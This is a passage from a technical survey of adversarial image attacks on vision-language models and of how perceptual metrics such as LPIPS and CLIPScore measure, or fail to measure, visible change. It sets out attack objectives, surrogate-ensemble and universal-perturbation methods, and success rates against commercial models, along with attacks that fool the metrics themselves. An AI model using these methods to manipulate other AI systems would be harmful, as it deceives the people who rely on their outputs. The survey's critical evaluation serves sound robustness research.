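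| PPGD | 7% (LPIPS 0.25) | 9% (LPIPS 0.5) | 25% (LPIPS 1) |
| LPA | 14% (LPIPS 0.25) | 27% (LPIPS 0.5) | 45% (LPIPS 1) |

The L∞ row gives some evidence about the altered dog picture, whose budget was 4/255. Participants called 11% of pairs different at that budget, not far above the false-alarm rate, and 39% at 8/255. Most surrogate-based attacks use budgets of 8/255 or more, so researchers cannot assume that such a change is invisible. The figures may not carry over exactly, because Laidlaw and colleagues made their images by attacking classifiers trained to resist each attack, and attacking another kind of model may leave a different pattern.

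At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, participants noticed 9% of the PPGD pairs and 27% of the LPA pairs. We can roughly correct for false alarms by assuming that people who see no difference still answer "different" 4.1% of the time. The corrected rates are 5% for PPGD, from (0.09 − 0.041)/0.959, and 24% for LPA. PPGD may stop further below the limit, or LPA may find changes that are more visible than their LPIPS distances suggest. An LPIPS limit therefore does not determine how visible an attack will be, and viewers' answers for one attack are poor evidence about another.

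Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA as imperceptible even when it reduces their most robust ImageNet-100 classifier to 2.4% accuracy. That result uses the limit of 0.5, at which participants noticed more than a quarter of the changes, so "hard to notice in a one-second view" would be a fairer description.

A better way to choose a limit is to decide how often viewers may notice the change, then find a distance that achieves that rate. If at most 10% of answers may be "different", even 0.25 is too high for LPA, while 0.5 would be low enough for PPGD. These results apply only to similar images viewed in similar conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues also used 0.5 on the very small photographs of CIFAR-10, but their viewers judged only images from ImageNet-100. The same noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the true threshold may differ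 between images.

Whether people notice a change depends as much on the viewing conditions as on the LPIPS distance. These participants knew they were looking for a difference and saw both versions in quick succession. Someone scrolling past the altered image alone would probably notice less, because they have nothing to compare it with, while an investigator who can switch between the two versions for several minutes would notice more.

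### What the correlation of 0.94 covers

The correlation of 0.94 between AlexNet's LPIPS distances and perceptibility compares averages for whole attacks. Such a correlation can be high even if the distance is useless within each attack. Here is an invented example with three images at each of two attack strengths:

| | LPIPS distances | Viewers who notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 15%, 10%, 5% |
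| Strong attack | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 45%, 40%, 35% |

The strong attack has a larger average distance than the weak one (0.6 versus 0.2), and viewers notice it more often on average (40% versus 10%). But within each attack, viewers notice the image with the largest distance least often.

The study's design also contributes to the high correlation, because each attack appears at three strengths, and stronger versions are both more visible and further from the original on almost any measure. LPIPS still did better than L2 on the same images, which supports using it to compare attacks on average, but not to predict whether people would notice the change in a particular picture.

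### Studies in which distances failed to fit perception

Two other studies were less encouraging about measuring visible change, though neither tested LPIPS. In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) examined the pixel norms L0, L2 and L∞. They asked people to identify altered thumbnails of handwritten digits and small photographs. Two altered versions of the same thumbnail could be equally far from the original under one of these norms and still lead people to different answers.

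That experiment tests whether people still see the same content. In a normal-sized photograph, people notice changes that are much too small to make them give the object another name. A limit that preserves the label can therefore be much looser than one that hides the change.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* directly tests when people notice a change to an image. The researchers showed participants a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and let them strengthen an alteration step by step with the arrow keys. Participants stopped when they could just tell the altered image from the original, and they could go back to check. Of the ten kinds of alteration, eight changed chosen sets of pixel values and two came from standard attacks on an image classifier called Inception V3. The researchers kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

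If a distance fits human perception, all just-noticeable versions of one photograph should be equally far from the original. The researchers found a way to test this for every pixel norm at once. The general pixel norm is

$$\|x'-x\|_p=\left(\sum_i|x'_i-x_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

If an alteration changes s values by the same amount a, its ℓp norm is a·s^(1/p). If this norm predicted when people notice a change, two alterations with the same s would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. On the cat photograph, the researchers compared changing 288 red values at random places with changing 288 red values around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a = 62 and the change around the eyes at a = 37. No choice of p can account for this difference, because pixel norms ignore where a change falls.

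A distance based on a neural network did no better. The researchers measured how far each just-noticeable alteration of the macaw moved the embedding in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for one of the attacks, although both were only just visible. Two older measures also failed. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and earth mover's distance measures how much one image's distribution of values must shift to match the other's. The norm with p = 3 was the most consistent measure tested, but it still varied considerably.

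These results conflict less with those of Laidlaw and colleagues than they appear to. The failed embedding came only from the end of Inception V3, while LPIPS draws on several layers of a network. Inception V3 was also the network under attack, and an attack designed to change its output would naturally move its last layer a long way, even when people saw very little change. This is a reason to measure the distance with a separate network.

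The studies also set different standards. In the panda, macaw and cat experiment, a distance had to give the same value for every just-noticeable version of a picture. Laidlaw and colleagues required only that the average distance rise with the average rate of noticing, which is much easier to satisfy. LPIPS might well fail the stricter test, because it averages over all positions with equal weight, including parts of a picture that attract attention, such as eyes. The 9% and 27% for two attacks at the same LPIPS limit also suggest that it might fail.

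The viewing times differed too. Participants who controlled the alteration themselves spent about a minute on each trial, so their answers show what a careful observer can detect. Laidlaw and colleagues gave participants one-second views, so their results show how often a brief look is enough to detect a change.

### Comparing an attack with harmless edits

LPIPS distances mean little to most readers on their own, so some researchers also report the distances that ordinary image processing produces. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, for an attack that changes how confident a vision-language model appears to be in its answer but leaves the answer exactly as it was. A pixel budget of 8/255 limits the changes to the image. The search does not use LPIPS, which the researchers computed afterwards.

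| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving again as a high-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack, at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack changes an image about eleven times as much as saving it again does, and slightly less than the crop does. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that the change is small but not strictly imperceptible, and that close inspection reveals it in a minority of images. This conclusion is more careful than the common practice of treating changes within a budget of 8/255 as invisible, and it agrees better with the 39% that Laidlaw and colleagues found at that budget.

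The crop is a rather generous comparison because it moves the image's content slightly, which raises LPIPS even though nothing in the picture looks damaged. An attack adds a pattern instead, and the PPGD and LPA results suggest that two changes with the same LPIPS distance can differ in how easy they are to see. Harmless edits aren't necessarily invisible either, since some of Ghildyal and Liu's participants seemed to notice a shift of a single pixel. Random noise with the same pixel budget would be a useful extra comparison because it resembles the attack more closely than a crop does.

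One advantage of comparing with harmless edits is that, if the same software computes every distance, the ratios between them are meaningful even to a reader who doesn't know which form of LPIPS it uses. Comparing numbers across papers is riskier. An image at 0.067 in the unweighted squared form would be at 0.26 in the root form, just above the smallest limit that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. If the 0.067 were in the root form, the image would be far below that limit.

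### Why an average hides the visible cases

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four models on three sets of questions, with 1,000 images for each of the twelve combinations. The mean LPIPS distance in each combination ranged from 0.051 to 0.080, but the largest distance ranged from 0.226 to 0.385, so the most altered images were several times further from their originals than average.

A mean of 0.067 can come from very different sets of images. All 1,000 could be at 0.067, or 950 could be at 0.055 and the other 50 at 0.295, four times as far as the crop. If viewers noticed the change only in those 50, the attack would be visible in one image out of twenty, and readers could not tell this from the mean.

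Images that the attack failed to change have a distance of zero, so they can also lower the mean. In this study, 6.1% of the attack's stored results were identical to the original images, either because the search found nothing useful or because rounding to whole pixel values removed the change. An evaluator should check whether an average includes these images or any other failed attacks.

An LPIPS limit in the attack's constraint applies to every image, so the largest possible distance is known in advance. A mean reported afterwards gives no such bound, so a paper that uses LPIPS only in its results should also report the largest distance and the share of images above a stated value. A claim about a single image should be based on that image's own distance rather than on the mean or the maximum.

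### Small changes that add up

Even a well-chosen limit covers only one comparison, between an original and one altered version. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov (2025) studies inputs that a person cannot tell apart and points out that this relation is often not transitive. Suppose people notice a change in brightness only when it exceeds 2%. They cannot tell a brightness of 100 from 101.5, or 101.5 from 103, but they can tell 100 from 103.

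Kamberov proves that chains of invisible changes limit what any classifier can achieve. The dog photograph can be turned into the cat photograph in 255 steps, with no pixel value changing by more than 1 in each step. Presumably, nobody can see a single step. A classifier that labels the first image "dog" and the last one "cat" must change its label at some step, so it gives different labels to two images that look the same. Adversarial training cannot prevent this, and neither can making the limit smaller, as long as it still allows one step.

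This doesn't excuse the error on the altered dog picture. The images in the middle of the chain are blends of a dog and a cat, and people would have no settled label for them, so a classifier has to set a boundary somewhere. But the altered dog picture is at most four such steps from a clear photograph of a dog. Kamberov's result rules out a classifier that never separates two indistinguishable images, but a classifier could still avoid such errors on ordinary photographs.

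If someone edits an image ten times, and each edit moves it by 0.1 in the root form of LPIPS, the edits can together move it by as much as 1.0. Participants noticed 45% of LPA's changes at that limit. The check should therefore measure the distance between the final image and the original, even if each edit was too small to see.

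## Using CLIP embeddings as the goal of an attack

Many attacks on vision-language models use CLIP embeddings to define the goal. The attacker searches for the change that moves the image's embedding furthest in the desired direction, while a pixel budget or an LPIPS limit restricts how much the image may change. Success is measured only with a CLIP model during the search, so the attacked model or a person may interpret the result differently.

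### Three kinds of objective

Let φ be CLIP's image encoder, ψ its text encoder, x the source image and δ the change, with no pixel value changing by more than ε. The attack then solves one of three problems:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{untargeted:}\quad &\min_{\delta}\ \cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\phi(x))\\ \text{text-targeted:}\quad &\max_{\delta}\ \cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t))\\ \text{image-targeted:}\quad &\max_{\delta}\ \cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\phi(x_t))\end{aligned}$$

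For the dog photograph, an untargeted attack only has to move the embedding away from its starting point. A text-targeted attack moves it towards the text "a cat", and an image-targeted attack moves it towards the cat photograph. *Chain of Attack* (2024) reports that making a large vision-language model give an unrelated answer is much easier than making it give a chosen one. A successful untargeted attack also supports a weaker claim, that the model no longer identifies the dog.

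An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which is why a tiny change to each can move the embedding a long way. Let g be the list of rates at which the cosine rises with each value. For small changes the total rise is roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, and its maximum within the budget is

$$\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

which the attack reaches by moving every value by the full ε in the helpful direction. Random noise of the same size moves about half the values the wrong way, so most of its effect cancels out. If all the rates are equally large, the attack's effect is about 388 times the typical effect of the noise, 388 being the square root of 150,528. Real encoders follow this linear picture only roughly.

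### Why image targets tend to work better

A text target seems the natural choice if the attacker wants the model to output certain words. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared text and image targets in AttackVLM, an early attack that later researchers often use as a baseline. They gave each of a set of ImageNet photographs a randomly chosen caption as its target and allowed a budget of 8/255. For the image target, they generated a picture from the caption with Stable Diffusion.

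The text-targeted attack appeared far better when measured on the surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/32. The unaltered photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to the target caption, and the generated pictures had 0.313. The image-targeted attack raised the photographs' average to 0.302, and the text-targeted attack raised it to 0.570. On other models, the image-targeted attack did better. The next table gives the average CLIP similarity between the attacked model's answer and the target caption.

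| Attacked model | Unaltered | Text target | Image target | Image target, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

The table omits BLIP and BLIP-2 because their published text-target figures are identical to the last digit, probably through a copying error. Neither kind of target had much effect on Img2Prompt or LLaVA, since answers about unaltered photographs already score around 0.4. The last column shows results for an attacker who also submits many slightly different images to the attacked model and uses its answers to improve the change, so those gains depend on access to that model as well as on CLIP.

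Zhao and colleagues suggest that the text-targeted attack overfits the surrogate. The modality gap between images and texts could explain how. In the toy CLIP used earlier, the dog photograph has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and the text "a cat" has (1, 2, −2), so their cosine is 0. The first two numbers distinguish the animals, and the third only separates images from texts. If the attack lowers the photograph's third number from 2 to 0 and changes nothing else, the cosine with "a cat" rises to 0.60, which is progress on the attack's objective. But the cosine with "a dog" rises to 0.75, so the picture still matches "a dog" better.

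With the cat photograph (1, 2, 2) as the target, the same change would lower the cosine from 0.89 to 0.60. An image-targeted attack therefore has to alter the first two numbers, which distinguish the animals. The 0.570 figure fits this explanation because it is far above what actual pictures of the target reached. In another encoder, the gap may lie in a different direction, and the gain would then be lost. But the comparison doesn't test this explanation directly.

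Text targets can work. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) raised the cosine similarity between the image and a target caption on three CLIP models at once, and their attack succeeded on 68% of images against GPT-4.1. Using several surrogate models may filter out gains that exist in only one.

### From one surrogate to several

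With M surrogate encoders, an image-targeted attack usually maximises the average cosine:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos(\phi_i(x+\delta),\,\phi_i(x_t))$$

Attacks of this kind normally run a new search for every picture. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a network that takes the CLIP embedding of a target image and outputs a pattern to add to any unrelated photograph. The training loss closely resembles CLIP's own and pushes each altered photograph to be closer to its own target than to the other images in the batch. *AnyAttack* trains the network on the large LAION-400M image collection without labels, then fine-tunes it, in some versions with additional surrogates. The public version can run at a budget of 16/255, as in *VisInject* (2026).

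To test it, they used the altered photographs to search a set of captions with CLIP models other than the main surrogate. With CLIP ViT-B/16, a caption of the target came first for 14.8% of photographs, compared with 0.4% for AttackVLM's image-targeted version. Part of that gain came from the additional surrogates. Without them, the figure fell to 12.2% with ViT-B/16, and from 12.0% to 4.8% with the larger ViT-L/14.

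Two attacks from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, also match parts of the images. M-Attack compares crops of the altered image with the target, so a change that works only when the encoder processes the whole image gains little. This probably helps the attack transfer to other models. FOA-Attack also matches individual patches using optimal transport, which pairs the patches of two images to minimize the total mismatch.

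Kwak and colleagues compared these attacks with their own attack, SAGA, at a budget of 16/255. SAGA changes one image region after another, choosing those that receive the most attention in an open vision-language model. The researchers counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the attacked model's caption and the target text above 0.5.

| Attack | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Mean LPIPS |
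|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 7% | 2% | 7% | 3% | 0.335 |
| M-Attack | 57% | 22% | 62% | 17% | 0.228 |
| FOA-Attack | 62% | 25% | 65% | 18% | 0.229 |
| SAGA | 68% | 35% | 67% | 25% | 0.197 |

M-Attack, FOA-Attack and SAGA used the same three CLIP surrogates, so the differences in their success rates come from their methods. Each attack's success rate varies far more across target models than the three attacks' rates differ on any one model, so a success rate against GPT-4.1 is poor evidence of how well the same attack would work against Gemini 3 Pro.

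AnyAttack's results are hard to reconcile with its developers' statement that it transfers "seamlessly" to commercial systems. *Beyond Random Starts* reports an even lower success rate for it, averaging 0.4% over six open models. Both studies required the model to report the chosen target, which is a harder test than finding a caption with another CLIP model.

All four attacks had to keep pixel changes within 16/255, but their changes weren't equally visible. The LPIPS column shows that AnyAttack's images were on average 1.7 times as far from their originals as SAGA's.

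### One change for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to any picture. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, compute one by averaging the objective over a large set of images:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t))\right]$$

They also have an untargeted version, and they use a budget of 12/255. Because the pattern has to work on many encoders, they gathered pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP models. Computing with all 64 at every step would be slow, so each step uses only 16. They favour the models that the current pattern fools least, but still try models they have rarely used. Larger pools gave patterns that worked on more models, datasets and tasks.

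Kwak and colleagues also tested X-Transfer, which succeeded in at most 1% of cases. But the comparison isn't fair, because their X-Transfer images differ from the originals by an average of 20% of the intensity scale. The stated budget of 16/255 allows no value to change by more than 6.3%, so it can't account for that difference.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, took the opposite approach with UnivIntruder, which needs only one CLIP model. To avoid overfitting, the attack randomly rescales, rotates and moves the images during the search. It also compares directions instead of positions. If t is the target text and s is a text describing the source image, the attack raises

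$$\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x),\ \psi(t)-\psi(s)\big)$$

and lowers the same cosine for the other labels. Xu and colleagues introduced the subtraction to offset biases in the images used for the search, but it should also help with the modality gap. In the toy CLIP, the direction from "a dog" to "a cat" is (−1, 1, 0), exactly the direction from the dog photograph to the cat photograph. Lowering only the third number now gains nothing, because that direction has a cosine of 0 with the target direction.

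UnivIntruder's highest success rates are 85.1% on ImageNet classifiers, 84% on image search engines and 80% on vision-language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. A universal attack aims to work on as many images as possible, but not necessarily all of them, so a high success rate doesn't show that the pattern changed the model's answer about a particular image.

### Results on models from 2026

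The most recent results in *Beyond Random Starts* cover three commercial models released in 2026. The underlying attack, PRAFAttack, uses five surrogates and matches the target at several layers of each and in the final embedding. The paper compares starting the attack's search from random noise with starting it from the output of SPARK, a network trained on many pairs of source and target images. An attack counts as a success if the similarity rating is at least 0.5.

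| Start of the search | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Six open models, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 31.9% | 69.1% | 45.5% | 72.6% |
| SPARK | 36.8% | 72.1% | 50.7% | 76.2% |

So current models remain vulnerable to targeted changes computed without access to them, though to very different degrees. The success rate also depends on the kind of photograph. On ObjectNet, a separate collection of object photographs, the SPARK version succeeded on only 17.3% of images against GPT-6.1 Sol and 49.6% against Claude Opus 5.5.

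The budget makes an even larger difference. With three surrogates and a random start, PRAFAttack succeeded on 61.6% of images against the six open models at 16/255, but on only 22.5% at 8/255. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues found that 8/255 was enough against UniDiffuser, and that larger budgets increased LPIPS distances without bringing the answers closer to the target.

Viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of changes at 8/255, and changes up to twice that size are probably no harder to see. The highest success rates therefore come from images that are less likely to look the same as the originals.

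Untargeted attacks can score even higher. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports an 81.7% success rate against GPT-5.4 using three CLIP surrogates. An attack succeeds if another model no longer classifies the caption as a plausible description of the original image. Because the caption can be wrong in any way, this rate isn't comparable with the targeted ones above.

### Why a change computed on CLIP can affect another model

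Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out that a change computed on a surrogate must shift the embeddings in the attacked model's own encoder, and that this shift must then alter the model's answer.

A shift in an image's embeddings carries over directly to another model that uses the same encoder. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, attacked only the image encoder, pushing the embeddings of all of an image's regions away from their original values. The altered images misled several vision-language models that shared the encoder. The same images worked with different questions because the attack was optimized without using any question.

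*Robust CLIP* (2024) provides stronger evidence that the encoder is responsible. At a budget of 4/255, images altered to mislead OpenFlamingo also misled LLaVA, and vice versa. The two models both used CLIP as their encoder, but they had different language models and different modules connecting these to the encoder. The transferred attacks stopped working when the researchers gave the attacked model a robust encoder, one further trained on adversarial examples.

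Encoders that learned from similar images and captions may respond to some of the same patterns. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested this by using four surrogate encoders to attack LLaVA, whose own encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14. Their untargeted attack succeeded on 55.4% of images with the matching encoder, 36.6% with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, and 34.2% with SigLIP, which also learned from images and text. It succeeded on 19.6% with DINOv2, from a family trained on images alone.

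### Why it often fails to

An attack can do better on the surrogates but worse on other models. In one experiment in *Beyond Random Starts*, a version of SPARK with four times as many parameters reached a lower loss on the surrogates than the smaller version, on both training and new images, but succeeded less often against the attacked models (50.8% versus 53.4%). It had presumably learned patterns peculiar to the surrogates.

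To find the cause, Zhang, Bai and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP, which highlights the regions of a picture that contribute most to its match with a caption. Earlier attacks often shifted the highlighted regions on the surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14. On CLIP ViT-B/16, the shift largely disappeared for the same altered pictures, and the highlighted regions stayed on the main object, such as a dog. The shift caused by their own attack persisted on this second model.

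This finding is based on a few example pictures, but it is striking because the second encoder was also a CLIP model. A heat map showing that the surrogate no longer focuses on the dog is therefore poor evidence that the same is true of any other model.

The researchers' broader explanation is that models rely on different regions of an image, so an attack aimed at the surrogate's regions misses those that matter to other models. To measure this, they took the most important fifth of the regions for each model and divided the number that two models shared by the number that appeared in either model's set. The result was 0.112 for LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14, and 0.109 for LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16. Two random selections would give about 0.11. The models do rely on different regions, but LLaVA agrees no better with its own encoder, ViT-L/14, than with ViT-B/16, so this measure can't explain why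 the matching encoder was so much more effective as a surrogate.

The attack concentrates its changes on the regions that match the caption, and its budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture. Under its formula, a region three times as relevant as average may change by almost 21/255. When every pixel had the same limit, the success rate against LLaVA fell from 55.4% to 48.8%, still above the best earlier attack's 46.0%. Against Qwen2.5-VL, it fell from 39.0% to 31.2%, slightly below the earlier attack's 31.4%. Most of the reported advantage therefore comes from allowing larger changes in some regions than in others.

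The uneven version still had a slightly lower mean LPIPS than that earlier attack (0.037 versus 0.041). Moving the change from the grass to the dog's face doesn't necessarily raise LPIPS, even if people notice it sooner there.

### When one loss contains both a goal and a limit

The attacks described so far combine a CLIP goal with a fixed pixel budget. An attacker can also put the visible change into the loss itself. In schematic form, the attack then solves

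$$\min_{\delta}\ \underbrace{1-\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\phi(x_t))}_{\text{distance from the target}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,\,x+\delta)}_{\text{visible change}}$$

The weight λ sets the price of visible change. Suppose the search can choose between three altered versions of the dog photograph, with invented values:

| Version | Cosine with target | LPIPS | Loss, λ = 0.1 | Loss, λ = 0.5 | Loss, λ = 3 |
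|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.425 | **0.55** |
| B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.215 | **0.275** | 0.65 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.40 | **0.14** | 0.30 | 1.30 |

At λ = 0.1 the search picks C, which is closest to the target and has changed the most. At λ = 3 it picks A. At λ = 0.5 it picks B, because moving from B to C would raise the cosine by 0.10 but add 0.125 to the loss for visible change. If the distances in the table are in the root form, switching to the squared form with λ still at 0.5 makes the search pick C instead. Readers therefore need to know which form of LPIPS a paper uses to interpret its value of λ.

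A fixed limit of 0.2 would rule out C however high its cosine. A weight λ sets no such limit, so the same λ can leave one picture almost untouched and change another a great deal if the cosine rises steeply enough to outweigh the penalty. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack also uses a penalty, but it enforces a fixed limit as well.

A loss can have several terms without any of them limiting visible change. The loss of Zhang, Bai and colleagues sums three cosine distances, all of which the attack tries to increase. PRAFAttack's loss weights the final embedding, the intermediate layers and the patches differently. These weights balance the attack's goals against each other, and only the pixel budget limits visible change.

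If the loss includes LPIPS, the search optimises it along with the cosine between CLIP embeddings, and may lower the LPIPS distance without making the change less visible.

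## Testing whether the distance itself has been fooled

LPIPS and CLIP distances are computed with neural networks, so small changes to an image can make them inaccurate, just as small changes can cause a classifier to mislabel an image. If an attack produces an image for which the distance is inaccurate, the reported score is calculated correctly but no longer reflects what a person would see.

An LPIPS distance can be wrong in either direction. One that is too low supports an attacker's claim that an altered image looks like the original, while one that is too high helps someone get a copied photograph past a filter that searches for near-duplicates.

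### Wrong in both directions

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, produced both errors. Let x be a photograph, x′ an altered version of it and b a different photograph. They solved two problems:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{too low:}\quad &\min_{x'}\ \|x'-b\|_2^2\quad \text{subject to}\quad d(x,x')\le\beta\\ \text{too high:}\quad &\max_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|x-x'\|_2^2\le r\end{aligned}$$

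The "too low" attack moves the pixel values as close to b as it can while keeping the LPIPS distance within the limit β. The researchers set β by measuring the LPIPS distance between x and a slightly noisy copy of it. Over 30 photographs, the altered images' L2 distance from the originals was on average 16.2 times that of the noisy copies, although their LPIPS distances were equal. Some altered images looked wildly different from their originals. These results are for LPIPS computed with the VGG network. The SqueezeNet network did little better, at 15.2 times.

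The "too high" attack keeps the L2 change small and raises LPIPS as far as it can. With VGG, the LPIPS distance between the altered images and their originals was 3.12 times the average distance between two different photographs in the collection. With SqueezeNet, it was 1.74 times the average. The researchers judged visible change by L2 and by eye, without a study of viewers.

Both attacks work because LPIPS is far more sensitive to some changes than to others. For a very small change v, the LPIPS distance is about

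$$\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv$$

where H is a table of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues show how fast LPIPS rises in different directions. In tests on small images, the largest eigenvalue was on average about 112 million times the smallest, so two changes of the same L2 size can differ by that factor in LPIPS.

Kettunen and colleagues also proposed a repair, E-LPIPS, which averages the distance over many random transformations T:

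$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_T\left[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(x'))\right]$$

Each T applies the same random combination of shifts, flips, colour changes and shrinking to both images. E-LPIPS also compares more layers of the network and switches off a random 1% of the activations each time. The "too low" attack now reached only 3.0 times the L2 distance of the noisy copy, even though the attacker knew about the transformations and optimised over them. The changes to the network's layers lowered this ratio from 16.3 to 14.5, adding shifts and flips lowered it to 10.8, colour changes to 6.3, shrinking to 4.6, and switching off activations to 3.0.

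E-LPIPS agreed with human judgments on BAPPS about as well as LPIPS did, scoring 69.2% against 68.7% and 70.1% for the two LPIPS versions. But the "too high" attack could still raise the E-LPIPS distance between an image and a slightly changed copy to 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs.

### Flipping a metric's choice

Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested a wider range of metrics in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*. They used 12,227 BAPPS triplets in which every viewer had chosen the same candidate as closer to the reference. They altered that candidate until the metric rated the other one as closer. One attack changed many pixel values by at most about 4/255. Another changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's scores.

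The table gives the share of choices that flipped, counting only triplets on which the metric's choice had matched the viewers'. DISTS and WaDIQaM-FR are two other metrics based on neural networks.

| Metric | Many small changes | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 88% | 66% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | almost 100% | 31% |

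LPIPS did badly under both attacks, although it matches human judgments more often than L2 or SSIM does when there is no attack. The researchers inspected the altered images themselves and found the changes invisible, but they did not have new viewers check them. The images were only 64 pixels wide, so a changed pixel might be noticeable in some of them.

Many of the flips carry over to metrics that the attacker never used. Ghildyal and Liu fooled the AlexNet version of LPIPS by bending images slightly, and kept 2,726 cases in which they could see no change. They then added 20 steps of small pixel changes, also computed on AlexNet. The resulting images flipped a share of the choices that each of the other metrics had got right: 43% for the VGG version of LPIPS, 33% for both DISTS and E-LPIPS, 12% for L2 and 11% for WaDIQaM-FR.

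Two versions of LPIPS are therefore poor checks on each other. The attack changed almost all of WaDIQaM-FR's choices when it targeted that metric directly, but only about one in nine when it targeted LPIPS. When checking a finished image, using a metric that was not part of the attack can matter more than using one that is hard to attack.

### A high CLIPScore without the content

The image-to-text cosine behind CLIPScore is just as easy to inflate. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises one image's average cosine with several texts. It penalizes cosines that differ too much from each other and pixel values outside a set range. Neither penalty limits how far the image may move from the original, so the method alone gives no reason to expect the altered image to look the same.

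Chen and colleagues altered a picture of sunflowers to match the titles and artists of ten famous artworks. The average cosine similarity between the picture and these texts reached about 0.66, and the highest, for the *Mona Lisa*, was 0.709. A good caption often has a cosine of only about 0.3 with its own picture, so the altered sunflowers probably matched the *Mona Lisa* text better than a real picture of the painting would. A score far above what real pictures of the target get is therefore a warning sign, and an evaluator can check for it by scoring a few real pictures with the same CLIP model.

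The researchers found that the inflated scores depended heavily on colour. When they converted the altered images to greyscale, the scores fell by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for unaltered images. At those rates, an altered image's cosine of 0.66 would fall to about 0.24, and an unaltered image's 0.30 to about 0.27. Their test flags an image if the drop and the drop as a share of the original score each exceed a separate threshold. On altered and unaltered photographs from 25 ImageNet categories, the test was right 91% of the time.

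That figure may be optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the thresholds repeatedly and describe no separate set of images for the final test. They argue that an attacker would have to accept a lower score to avoid detection, but they did not run such an attack. They also doubt that the test works for every method, particularly when altered images score about as high as unaltered ones. An attacker could add the same amount to each pixel's red, green and blue values, and that pattern would survive the conversion to greyscale. A large drop is therefore good evidence that someone tampered with the score, but we can conclude little from a small one.

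### Training LPIPS on attacks

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) applied adversarial training to LPIPS in *R-LPIPS*. They refitted its channel weights to the human choices in BAPPS, but at each step an attack altered one of the two candidate images to make the metric rank the pair wrongly.

To compare LPIPS with R-LPIPS, researchers altered photographs from ImageNet-100 to raise their LPIPS distance from the originals, changing no pixel value by more than 0.05. Nearly all of the altered photographs had an LPIPS distance above 0.5. R-LPIPS rated the same images as very close to their originals, and its distances stayed below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself.

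The researchers call the changes nearly imperceptible, which is doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 is almost 13/255, well above the 8/255 at which viewers noticed 39% of changes. 0.5 is also a weak threshold, because it comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' root form of LPIPS, while R-LPIPS uses the squared form with newly fitted weights.

The same problem affects an experiment in which Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked a classifier trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The classifier still labelled 9.8% of images correctly when the attack was limited to an LPIPS distance of 0.5, but only 0.2% when it was limited to an R-LPIPS distance of 0.5. The researchers present the R-LPIPS attack as stronger, but if R-LPIPS gives lower distances for the same change, a limit of 0.5 allows more change.

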